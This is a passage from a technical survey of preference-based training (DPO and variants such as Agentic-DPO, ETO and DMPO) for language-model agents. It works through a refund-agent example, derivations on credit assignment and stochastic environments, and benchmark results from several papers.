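The same action can be written in several ways, a problem that has no equivalent in chat training. For example, a look-up command does the same thing whatever the order of its arguments. If both texts in a pair issue the same command, any consistent label on them reflects formatting. Chen and Yuille point out that even when the commands differ, the margin contains one part for the decision and another for how the text expresses it. DPO cannot separate the two parts, so it may lower the loss by changing the agent's style.

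If a preference pair includes a few turns after each action, it also contains text that the agent did not write, such as database records, and the code has to mask those tokens out of the loss. In the derivation, the environment's probabilities are the same for the policy and the reference, so they cancel in the log-ratio. But a language model assigns its own probabilities to the tokens in a record, and these don't cancel because training changes them.

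Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a rule for supervised fine-tuning that also applies to preference training. The loss covers the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and excludes tool results, page content, and user and system messages. An agent trained on tool results learns to invent them. Masking mistakes can go unnoticed. For example, the chat template of the Qwen3.5 models lacks the markers that a common training library uses to find the agent's own text, so a run with the "assistant only" option can train on no tokens and still finish normally. Verma recommends checking that the mask is as long as the token sequence and selects at least one token, then reading one decoded example with the mask laid over it.

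### Where the states come from

Recorded expert trajectories are the easiest source of states to obtain, but they cover situations that a competent agent reaches and few that follow a mistake. The agent's own attempts include its mistakes, but collecting them requires running the agent in a real or simulated environment. Logs from a deployed agent have the most realistic mix of states, though usually with only one action in each.

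Whichever source a developer uses, training changes which states the agent reaches most often. In the running example, DPO raises the probability of a look-up from 0.30 to 0.83, so the agent sees an order record nearly three times as often. A dataset that sampled states as often as the old agent reached them would have few pairs from states with an order record, where the tendency to refund regardless of the record does harm.

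Collecting new pairs during training reduces the mismatch between the policy that generated the pairs and the policy being trained. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) trains in rounds, each of which explores a new batch of problems with the current policy, makes step-level pairs from the results and runs DPO on them. This also allows repeated improvement instead of a single step, since each round's labels reflect a better policy than the last.

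### Where the labels come from

The sources of labels differ mainly in whose behaviour they assume after the action:

| Source | What the label reflects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | The expert's choice, given how the expert would go on | Other good actions count as wrong, and the agent may not manage the follow-up |
| Rollouts | How the agent fares after each action | Noisy, and needs an environment that can return to the same state |
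| Tree search | How attempts guided by the search fare | Needs many rollouts and resets |
| Learned critic | A network's estimate of the Q-value | Unreliable for actions that are rare in its data |
| Rule checker | Whether the action breaks a rule now | Ignores later consequences |
| Person | A forecast of what will follow | The assumption behind the forecast is usually unstated |

Telling human judges who will finish the task can partly fix the last weakness. For the refund agent, "Which action is better if this agent finishes the task?" and "Which is better if a careful colleague takes over?" have different answers, so no single score can explain the preferences in a dataset that mixes the two questions.

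The source of the labels also affects the size of the margin. Suppose the shop runs the agent once from each action and prefers the action that succeeds, discarding ties. If the look-up leads to success 90% of the time and an immediate refund 60% of the time, the look-up wins with probability $0.9\times 0.4 = 0.36$ and loses with probability $0.1\times 0.6 = 0.06$, so it wins 86% of the remaining pairs. Its odds of winning, 6 to 1, are the ratio of the two actions' odds of success. These labels therefore follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the log-odds of success as the score. Going from 98% to 99% success raises that score about as much as going from 50% to 67%.

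Critics and searches are more often used only to rank actions. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) marks the step with the larger Q-value as preferred, however small the gap. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) treats this as an advantage, because ranking two steps after the same opening does not require a calibrated estimate of either one's chance of success. However, using only the ranking brings back the problem of unanimous labels. Zhang and colleagues apply label smoothing to their critic's preference labels, which gives the loss a finite minimum, but at the same margin for every pair.

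A developer who has estimates of both Q-values can preserve the size of the gap between them by giving the pair a weight of $p = \sigma(\hat Q(s,a_c) - \hat Q(s,a_r))$ and the reversed pair a weight of $1-p$. The loss is then lowest when the margin equals the estimated gap. *TGPO* (2025), a method for web agents, instead multiplies each pair's loss by the gap between the two actions' total rewards, divided by the standard deviation of rewards in that state. This concentrates training on decisions with a lot at stake. It does not change the margin that minimises each pair's loss, so if each pair is labelled in only one direction, training still pushes the margin up without limit.

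### Choosing the rejected action

At the start of training, every pair has the same gradient weight, 0.5, even if the agent would almost never take the rejected action. If the policy is a table of logits, lowering the logit of an action with probability 0.001 by 0.15 moves less than 0.0002 of probability to the other actions. The same change to an immediate refund, which has probability 0.6, moves about 0.04. The useful rejected actions are mistakes the agent actually makes, so it is better to sample them from the agent than to invent them or take them from another model.

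*Agentic-DPO*, the method of Chen and Yuille, builds its whole dataset this way, with expert trajectories as the source of both states and labels:

1. Fine-tune the agent on the expert's actions, and freeze a copy as the reference.
2. In each expert state, sample four candidate actions from the current agent without carrying them out.
3. Parse each candidate into a tool and its arguments. Drop those that cannot be parsed, and those that match the expert's action once the arguments are in a standard form.
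4. Pair the expert's action with the remaining candidate that the agent finds most probable. If none remains, skip the state for this round.
5. Train on the preference loss plus 0.5 times the imitation loss, and then return to step 2 with the updated agent, for five rounds in all.

When the expert looks up the order, four samples from the cloned refund agent include at least one immediate refund 97% of the time. The refund is then the rejected action because it is the most likely mistake, and escalation is rejected in fewer than 2% of the pairs. After training has brought the probabilities of refund, lookup and escalation to 0.10, 0.83 and 0.07, all four samples match the expert in 47% of cases, which yield no pair. Escalation is now the rejected action in a third of the remaining pairs. Resampling therefore shifts the comparisons towards the errors the agent still makes, including escalation,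 which was absent from the shop's original pairs.

The procedure does not check whether the rejected action is worse than the chosen one. If escalating is as good as looking up the order, *Agentic-DPO* still trains against escalating. A rollout or a rule check on each rejected candidate would catch some of these cases but require extra computation.

### How much the pairs contributed in Agentic-DPO

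Chen and Yuille also use what they call policy-preserving augmentation. They present the same decision in several forms by changing the syntax of the command or consistently renaming the tools, and both actions in a pair always use the same form. In another version, they insert an earlier mistake and its correction into the history without changing the current decision. The training data then includes some states that follow an error, which the expert trajectories lack.

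The gains need separating, because multiple renderings also help plain imitation. Chen and Yuille tested Qwen3.5 models on StableToolBench, which scores tool calls, on the retail part of τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers, and on Mind2Web, which scores steps on web pages. These are their success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Test and model size | Imitation | Imitation with multiple renderings | Full method |
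|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, 2B | 57.1 | 83.4 | 90.9 |
| StableToolBench, 9B | 78.5 | 92.2 | 94.1 |
| τ-bench retail, 2B | 18.0 | 22.1 | 35.2 |
| τ-bench retail, 9B | 21.7 | 23.8 | 41.4 |
| Mind2Web, 9B | 45.6 | 52.4 | 64.4 |

In the first row, adding the renderings alone gained 26.3 of the total 33.8 points. But the contributions overlap, because the method scored 88.0 without any renderings. If the preference stage were added first, it would account for 30.9 points and the renderings for 2.9. On τ-bench, where an agent must complete a whole conversation, the renderings did little for imitation, and most of the gain came with the preference stage.

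The benefit of the renderings should be clearest on tools with unfamiliar names or descriptions. On that test, the 2B model scored 76.6% without renderings and 85.5% with them. The score for imitation with renderings is unclear because it is 81.1% in the paper's main results but averages about 61% in the breakdown by type of change.

Other ablations tested the imitation loss. Without the initial fine-tuning, the agent scored zero because its outputs were not valid commands. With the initial fine-tuning but no imitation loss during preference training, it scored 72.5%. Preference training starts from roughly the 83.4% reached by imitation with renderings, so the preference loss alone apparently made the agent worse. One reason to add the imitation loss is that DPO can lower the probability of the chosen action itself.

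It is less clear why the combination works so well. Chen and Yuille prove that when rejected actions are drawn at random from the reference, the preference loss at first pushes the logits in the same direction as the imitation loss. The strength of the push is $\beta/2$ for the preference loss and $\lambda$ for the imitation loss. At their settings these are 0.004 and 0.5, so the preference loss adds less than 1% to the push. Using the most likely mistake as the rejected action changes the direction of the push but not its scale. They treat imitation with renderings as the zero-round version of the method, so the full method also trains more on the expert's actions. The ablations don't include a run with the same extra imitation but no preference loss, so some of the improvement credited to the pairs may come from the extra imitation.

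The method needs little sampling. Performance rose as the number of candidates per state increased from one to between two and four, then levelled off. The 9B model did best after a single round, while the 2B model improved over several rounds before it began to overfit. On τ-bench, each training step took 1.6 times as long as an imitation step, while a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long because it had to run new conversations. The success rate was 40.0% for GRPO and 41.4% for the full method, a difference well within the variation between runs.

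*Agentic-DPO* compares actions only in states that an expert visited, apart from the inserted mistakes. If the shop's experts always look up the order first, the agent never trains on how to recover after refunding the wrong customer. Chen and Yuille recommend the method for tasks where the expert data already cover the important decisions.

### Pass and fail verdicts on the same page

Many deployed agents have a guardrail, a program that passes or fails each action. Verma turns these results into preference pairs for a web agent. The code groups logged steps that have the same web address, page-content hash and user goal. Within each group, it pairs every action that passed with every action that failed. For example, if the goal called for high priority on a form, an action that set the field to "High" might be paired with one that set it to "Low".

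The prompt for each pair contains the screenshot, the page's structure and the goal, but not the earlier history, so two attempts that took different routes can share a state. This works if the right action depends only on what is on the page. It fails if, for example, the agent has already submitted the form and should not submit it again. The hash can also separate visits that should match, because a changed date or advertisement changes the hash.

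Pairing every passing action with every failing action in a state can also produce more pairs than there are verdicts. Three passing and four failing actions give twelve pairs from seven verdicts, so a few states with many judged actions can dominate the dataset. Taking the same number of pairs from each state would prevent that.

A guardrail's verdict covers whether an action is allowed, not how well it will turn out. A guardrail that forbids refunds without a look-up would reject the immediate refund and pass both the look-up and escalation. Because both pass, they never form a pair, and the agent learns nothing about which is better. If the guardrail also blocks forbidden actions in deployment, the main gain from training is that the agent attempts fewer of them.

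Verma gives no results for an agent trained this way, but says it should have a higher pass rate than the fine-tuned model it started from before the developer goes further. According to the book, trajectories from a stronger model can supply DPO pairs because the loss works on fixed examples, but they have to be rewritten in the agent's own command format. The book also says that a developer should not feed them to an on-policy algorithm such as GRPO as if the agent had produced them.

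### Forks between using a skill and skipping it

Waiting for two logged attempts to reach the same state is slow. If the environment allows it, a developer can create the comparison by stopping an attempt, forcing each action in turn and running both branches to the end. In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for one decision, whether an agent should call a ready-made procedure, or "skill", that looks relevant.

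A skill's relevance was a poor guide to whether calling it would help. Across 513 tasks run both with and without skills, access to skills improved the outcome in 13.5% of cases, worsened it in 8.4% and made no clear difference in the rest. In one failure, a user asked for 100 shares at a limit of $150. The agent called a relevant skill, for placing stock orders, which led it to fetch the live price of $227.16. It then placed the order at that price instead of the user's limit, and the account could not cover it. Without the skill, the agent placed the order correctly.

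In labelling each pair, a branch that succeeds is preferred to one that fails. If both succeed, the one with fewer steps is preferred, and if both fail, the fork is discarded. Preferring the shorter branch provides a label in the many cases where the skill does not affect success, but it also adds a per-step penalty to the Q-value that the labels reflect. Most of the pairs favoured skipping the skill.

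Chen and colleagues add an instruction to the prompt to force each of the two branches, then remove it for training so that both continuations follow from the original state. The loss covers only what the agent writes in the first three turns after the fork, not the observations. It excludes later turns because the branches have diverged by then, and differences between them may have little to do with the original choice.

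They tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, after one round of training on different kinds of pair:

| Pairs used | Tasks completed (%) | Skill calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 2.55 |
| Whole attempts only | 75.0 | 1.30 |
| Forks at uncertain points only | 70.3 | 1.77 |
| Forks at skill calls only | 80.5 | 4.29 |
| Whole attempts and forks at uncertain points | 82.8 | 0.66 |

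Training only on pairs that branched at uncertain points made the agent worse, even though the two actions in each pair started from the same state. Pairs that branched at skill calls raised success, but the agent then called skills more than four times per task, and fewer than half of those calls ran properly. Only the mixture that included pairs of whole attempts improved both success and skill use. The published success rates are all consistent with a test of 128 tasks, for which the sampling error would be about three percentage points, so the ranking of the two best results is uncertain.

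The choice of where to fork affected the amount of sampling more than the success rate. Chen and colleagues fork where the model is least certain of its next token, which gave 82.8% success in the mixture. Forking at every skill call gave the same rate but needed about three times as much sampling, and forking at random positions gave 80.5%. After three rounds, the agent completed 86.7% of tasks, compared with 78.9% for the original agent with no skills. A fourth round lowered the score to 85.2%, and by then few forks produced a usable pair.

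### Pairs from tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can try alternative actions at every decision in an attempt. It starts from the opening state and repeatedly moves down the tree of actions tried so far, favouring branches with good average results and giving a bonus to those it has rarely visited. At the edge of the tree, it tries a new action, follows it to an outcome and updates the averages along the path. Each state with several branches then supplies preference pairs of actions taken from that same state.

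*Agent Q* (2024) makes preference pairs from action choices in web browsing. At each page, it ranks the actions the search tried by combining their average results with a language model's ratings, then trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. The ratings help when the search has tried an action too few times to give a stable average. On a restaurant-booking task, the success rate rose from 18.6% to 81.7% after training, and to 95.4% when the trained agent could also search before acting.

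The averages reflect a stronger policy than the agent's own, because the search returns more often to branches that did well. For the refund agent, a search would try both refusing and refunding after a look-up found no record, then visit the refusal branch more often. This would raise the look-up's average, which might overtake that of an immediate refund before any training had corrected the habit. With too few visits, the look-up's average would still be low, as it is under the cloned policy.

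Search-generated pairs also bring DPO close to reinforcement learning. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a state from which the rest of the attempt either wins or loses, with probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l$ that add up to one. The gradient of the chance of winning is then

$$\nabla p_w = p_w\,p_l\,\left(\nabla\log p_w - \nabla\log p_l\right)$$

The bracket has the same form as in the DPO gradient, and only the weight differs. Here the weight is largest when the two outcomes are equally likely and is close to zero when the agent nearly always wins or loses. DPO's weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference, so it can remain high for a mistake that the agent hardly ever makes.

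The search behind *Agent Q* requires actions that can be undone, and Chen and colleagues note that their own tests do not fully capture tasks with irreversible effects. A refund agent can safely look up the same order repeatedly, but every payment it tries sends real money. The shop would have to run the search on a simulated copy of its systems, with simulated customers, so the Q-values used to label the preference pairs would reflect the behaviour of those customers rather than real ones.

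## Comparing whole trajectories of a language-model agent

To label a pair of actions, a judge has to predict how the rest of the task will go. A developer can avoid this by letting the agent attempt the same task twice and comparing the finished attempts. The comparison is often easy because many tasks come with a test of success, such as checking whether the right item is in the basket. But a single label then covers every action in both attempts.

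### How the state values cancel

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO for sequences of tokens, but the argument also holds for sequences of commands. It starts from the implicit reward of a single action under the optimal policy, $Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)$. If the action fully determines the next state, $Q^*$ is simply the immediate reward plus the value of that next state. Solving for the reward gives

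$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Now add up the rewards over an attempt with $T$ steps. The value of every intermediate state appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V^*(s_1) - V^*(s_{T+1})$$

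The last term is zero if the attempt has finished, because a finished task has no future reward. If both attempts start in the same state, $V^*(s_1)$ cancels when we subtract one total from the other. Applying the Bradley–Terry model to the total rewards then gives the loss for a pair of attempts $\tau_c$ and $\tau_r$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t\in\tau_c}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - \beta\sum_{t\in\tau_r}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)$$

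The two attempts can have different lengths. The loss is the same as if each attempt were one long action with the environment's text masked out. The derivation also shows that, at the optimum, the term for each action is that action's advantage.

Rafailov and colleagues also extend the earlier proof that DPO's form of reward loses no generality. Two step-by-step reward functions count as equivalent if they differ by $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state. For example, the shop could give the refund agent two points for opening an order record and take them back at the next step. No total would change, so the preferences between finished attempts and the best policy would stay the same. They prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

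All of this requires that both attempts start in the same state, that both run to the end, and that the environment responds predictably. If the starting states differ, the difference between their values stays in the equation, as it does with pairs of single actions. If an attempt stops early, the value of its last state stays in the equation too. When the refund agent has just opened a record that shows a valid purchase, that value is 4.95 points out of a possible 5, so a judge who scored the unfinished attempt at zero would miss nearly all of it.

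### Good and bad luck

The third condition always holds for single chat replies, since the next state is just the text so far plus the new token. It can fail for an agent. When a tool or a user responds at random, $Q^*$ contains the average value of the possible next states, but the attempt goes through only one of them. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, show that the total reward then contains an extra sum:

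$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\right]\right)$$

Each term measures how much better or worse the next state was than the agent could have expected. These terms do not cancel between two attempts, even if both serve the same customer.

The refund agent shows why. In the running example, 60% of requests are genuine, and a look-up costs 0.12 points. Suppose that for each customer the shop compares an attempt that looks up the order and then decides correctly with an attempt that refunds at once. The figures in the table are for the look-up attempt minus the immediate refund, with $\beta = 0.5$:

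| | Genuine request | No purchase on record |
|---|---|---|
| Margin under the optimal policy | 1.44 | 2.54 |
| Difference in luck | −1.56 | 2.34 |
| Difference in points scored | −0.12 | 4.88 |

Refunding a genuine customer at once was a risk that turned out well. Bradley–Terry judges who go by the points scored would prefer the look-up attempt in 47% of these comparisons, while the optimal policy's margin implies 81%. The luck averages to zero over all customers, but that does not remove this mismatch, because DPO pushes the policy to match the percentage for each kind of pair.

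Trained on these pairs alone, the agent would find a valid purchase and then refuse the refund. DPO needs a margin of −0.12 for genuine requests and 4.88 for the others. The first actions are the same in both cases, so the gap of 5 has to come from what the agent does after the look-up. Refusing when there is no purchase can gain an implicit reward of at most 1.15, because its probability cannot exceed one. The implicit reward of the correct refund must therefore fall to −3.85 or lower, which takes its probability from 90% to 0.04% or less. Adding attempts with a wrong decision after the look-up would prevent this extreme, but the labels would still imply two different values for the look-up itself.

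Xiong and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 90%, the luck is no more than four times the square root of the summed variances of the individual steps. They say that the trajectory loss is valid only when the luck is zero, so they apply it to agents that solve mathematics problems by writing code, where the code determines the interpreter's output. They labelled attempts only by their final answers and collected new attempts between rounds. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's score from 46.1% to 51.2% on the MATH competition problems, and from 77.5% to 83.9% on the easier GSM8K. For random environments, they suggest training a value network to estimate the luck and subtracting the estimate inside the loss. They leave this for future work, and note that it would make the method harder to distinguish from ordinary reinforcement learning.

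*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) makes the same objection to using DPO for multi-turn conversations, because what a person asks next is highly random. The concern applies to data like that in *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), which compares whole dialogues of unequal length whose states include users' answers and tool results.

### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the refund agent makes two attempts at a request for which there is no purchase on record. Partway through training, the log-ratios of its actions are as follows:

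| Step | Chosen attempt | Log-ratio | Rejected attempt | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order | 0.2 | Looks up the order | 0.2 |
| 2 | Refuses the refund | 0.9 | Pays the refund | −0.8 |
| 3 | Explains the decision | 0.1 | Reports the payment to a supervisor | 0.4 |
| Total | | 1.2 | | −0.2 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the margin is $0.5\times(1.2+0.2) = 0.7$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.7) = 0.40$. The gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.7) = 0.33$, or 0.17 after multiplying by $\beta$. Training applies this weight of 0.17 to every action, pushing log-probabilities up in the chosen attempt and down in the rejected one.

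The two pushes cancel for the shared look-up. Paying the refund becomes less likely, as it should, but so does reporting the payment, which was the right thing to do after the mistake. The loss pushes against both equally. Another pair could correct this, such as one where the agent pays wrongly in both attempts but reports it in only one. In a long attempt with one bad decision, most of the push goes to harmless actions, so the correction has to come from many such pairs.

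Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs that a trained model can identify which parts of a response make it better or worse. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using only comparisons of whole summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing a salary of $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level position to a management one. The implicit rewards of individual tokens differed between the two summaries at both errors and were similar elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative, and a false salary in a short text is easier to locate than a bad decision early in a long task.

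Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, take the opposite view and list "no credit assignment" as a defect of DPO. They start from the same equation but object to using only its sum over the whole attempt. Their method, OREO, trains a value network alongside the policy and makes the equation hold from every step to the end of the attempt. It needs no pairs because it can learn from single attempts marked as successes or failures. They report that OREO beat DPO on mathematics problems and household tasks.

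The two positions are compatible. With enough pairs that combine the same actions in different ways, the totals determine the individual advantages. But a language-model agent's state includes its whole history, so two attempts that have diverged almost never reach the same state again. The agent then has to generalise from similar situations, and the theory does not guarantee that it will generalise correctly.

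### Expert attempts against the agent's failures

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) train an agent on pairs of trajectories, a method called exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO). They first fine-tune the agent on expert attempts. The agent then tries each training task once, and they pair its attempt with the expert's, marking the one with the higher final reward as preferred and discarding ties. They train the agent on these pairs with DPO, and can then repeat the process, using the new agent both to make the attempts and as the reference policy.

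They tested it on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school experiments, and ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks. These are average rewards for Llama-2-7B, multiplied by 100. The middle column adds the agent's own successful attempts to the imitation data, which shows how much comes from exploration without comparisons:

| Test | Imitation | Imitation with own successes | ETO |
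|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 67.4 | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new variations | 53.0 | 54.3 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, familiar settings | 60.0 | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, new settings | 67.2 | 66.4 | 72.4 |

The largest gain is on new task variations in ScienceWorld, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water. The ALFWorld gains are less certain because each test has only about 140 pass-or-fail tasks, which gives a sampling error of roughly four percentage points.

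Repeating the process soon stopped helping. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, the agent improved for two rounds and declined after the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the next two left the agent worse than imitation alone. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because every round reuses the same expert attempts and tasks. Training on comparisons also helped only after imitation. The untuned chat model scored 17.9 on WebShop, and training it directly on comparisons of its own attempts lowered this to 12.5. Fine-tuning it first on its own successes raised the score to 48.4, and training on comparisons then raised it to 51.2.

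Song and colleagues also tried pairs of actions on WebShop. They followed the expert up to some step, let the agent choose the next action, and judged that action by the final reward. With the same settings as for trajectories, the score fell to 8.3. A lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$ raised it to 62.8, about the level of imitation, and a mixture of action and trajectory pairs scored 64.3. They suspect that the final reward was too inaccurate a measure of a single action, so the experiment is only weak evidence against action pairs in general.

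ETO's data may have another weakness. The chosen attempt is nearly always the expert's and the rejected one the agent's, so the loss can fall if the agent learns to recognise the expert's writing style. The method also treats the agent as if it had gone wrong from the first step, which Song and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### DMPO: a different constraint

Shi and colleagues argue that ETO uses the wrong loss. In their account, the partition function $Z(s)$ differs from state to state, so it cannot cancel over several turns. Their alternative, direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), replaces the penalty on the policy with a penalty on the occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$, which is how often the policy reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. The objective becomes

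$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\left[r(s,a)\right] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)$$

The formal solution is $d^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$. $Z$ is now the same for all states, but each step of an attempt contributes a copy of $\beta\log Z$, so attempts of different lengths contribute different amounts. Shi and colleagues therefore scale the discount weights in each attempt to sum to one. Each attempt then contributes one copy, and the copies cancel when two attempts are compared.

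Because the state includes the history, the occupancy of a late step contains the probabilities of all the actions before it. The log-ratio of an early action therefore appears in the terms for every later step. Collecting these terms gives the weight on step $t$ of $T$:

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{\,t-1}\left(1-\gamma^{\,T-t+1}\right)}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and three steps, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.30. In the three-step pair above, they reduce the margin from 0.70 to 0.49 and raise the loss to 0.48. Training still lowers the probability of the report to the supervisor, but only 30% as strongly as it would for a first action. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the first action counts. As $\gamma$ approaches one, the weights approach 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so DMPO never becomes the ordinary trajectory loss.

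The argument that motivates DMPO is too strong. $\beta\log Z(s)$ is the value of the state and differs between states, but the telescoping sum removes it under the three conditions above. This still holds when attempts differ in length, and when rewards are discounted, provided the penalties are discounted too. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step weights then become 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

DMPO's weights also have a side effect: they can make an action less likely even though the chosen and rejected attempts both took it in the same state. Suppose two attempts share their first two actions, and the chosen one finishes in three steps while the rejected one takes six. The second action has a weight of 0.63 in the chosen attempt and 0.79 in the rejected one, so training lowers its probability. In the ordinary loss, the action's two terms cancel.

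Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be no policy that can reach their optimum. The formula for $d^*$ adjusts the frequency of each state-action pair separately, but an agent can't reach a successful last step more often without also taking the steps that lead to it more often. They describe the loss as a good approximation.

Their first experiment used noisy pairs, in which the rejected attempts included repeated actions and meaningless words. These are average rewards over three runs, again multiplied by 100:

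| Test | Llama-2-7B: DPO | Llama-2-7B: DMPO | Mistral-7B: DPO | Mistral-7B: DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.1 | 66.6 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 60.1 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 57.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 47.4 | 43.3 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| ALFWorld, new | 54.0 | 55.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

DMPO scored higher than plain DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, mostly by small margins. Plain DPO scored higher on familiar ALFWorld settings with both models, and its 4.1-point lead with Llama-2 is the largest difference in the table.

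The second experiment compared DMPO with ETO, which uses the plain DPO loss, after the noisy attempts had been removed. DMPO scored 70.1 on WebShop against 69.8 for ETO, 72.4 against 68.5 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, and 61.7 against 61.1 on new ones. Cleaning the data helped more than changing the loss, since it raised DMPO's own scores by 3.5, 10.5 and 3.3 points. Song and colleagues had reported ScienceWorld scores of 73.8 and 65.0 for ETO with the same base model, both higher than DMPO's. The two laboratories' results for ETO thus differ by about as much as DMPO's largest advantage over it.

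The weights seem to help with bad data. On ScienceWorld, DPO's score fell quickly as the noisy rejected attempts got longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly steady. On WebShop, a small $\gamma$ worked best with noisy pairs and a larger one with clean pairs. These results are consistent with the weights reducing the influence of noise late in a failed attempt. Removing such attempts is an alternative that keeps the ordinary loss.

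### Ranking the agent's own attempts

In *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), both attempts in each pair come from the agent being trained, which avoids the difference in style between expert and agent. The agent, also called OffSeeker, has 8 billion parameters and answers questions by searching the web. Its training questions take about 11 tool calls each. After fine-tuning on 33,000 attempts by stronger models, the agent made several attempts at each task. A language model scored these attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The developers then paired each of the top two with each of the bottom two and kept only the pairs whose scores differed, which produced about 21,000 pairs.

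The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after DPO, alongside WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned | After DPO | WebExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
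| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved the score on all six benchmarks, and also helped versions with 4 and 14 billion parameters on the two benchmarks reported for them. The individual gains are small. If the GAIA test had 103 questions, which is consistent with the percentages, the gain of 3.9 points is four questions. The experiments also didn't include a run in which the agent simply imitated its own best attempts, so we can't tell how much of the gain required the rejected ones.

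Zhou and colleagues put the cost of search calls during training at zero, compared with about $350 for 50 steps of GRPO in their own test. But the agent had to search the web to produce the attempts in the pairs. At four pairs per task, 21,000 pairs imply at least 5,250 tasks and 21,000 attempts. With 11 paid searches per attempt and the paper's price of $1 per thousand searches, those attempts would cost about $230. Because the dataset is fixed, a developer pays this only once and can reuse the pairs for every later run.

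### Weighting the steps that matter

If a developer knows which steps most affected the outcome, the loss can give them more weight. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) did this for sentences in chat replies. GPT-4 scored each sentence on five qualities, including correctness and clarity, and the loss multiplied the sentence's log-ratios by its score. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, two models trained this way had win rates about one percentage point higher than with DPO, with confidence intervals of roughly two points either way.

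*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea (TIPO) to agents that operate phone apps. Both attempts in each pair complete the task, but one reflects the habits of a user who puts privacy first and the other those of a user who prefers convenience. The privacy-first attempt might refuse an optional permission or log out afterwards. People recorded both versions of 151 tasks, averaging about 27 steps each, and most steps had nothing to do with privacy.

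TIPO aligns the two attempts step by step and inserts a "no action" placeholder wherever a step in one has no counterpart in the other. A scoring rule rates how strongly each step expresses a preference for privacy or convenience, and the difference between the two scores in a pair sets the pair's weight. Pairs in which the chosen step is a placeholder get a weight of zero. Each remaining pair has its own logistic loss, and the weight multiplies the margin inside it, like a separate $\beta$ for each step.

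| Method | Steps matching the recorded attempt (%) | Compliance with the user's preference | Tasks on which the two users got clearly different behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 65.2 | 36.9 | 59.3 |
| DPO | 65.3 | 31.9 | 59.3 |
| TIPO without the placeholder rule | 65.6 | 38.9 | 63.0 |
| TIPO | 65.6 | 46.2 | 66.7 |

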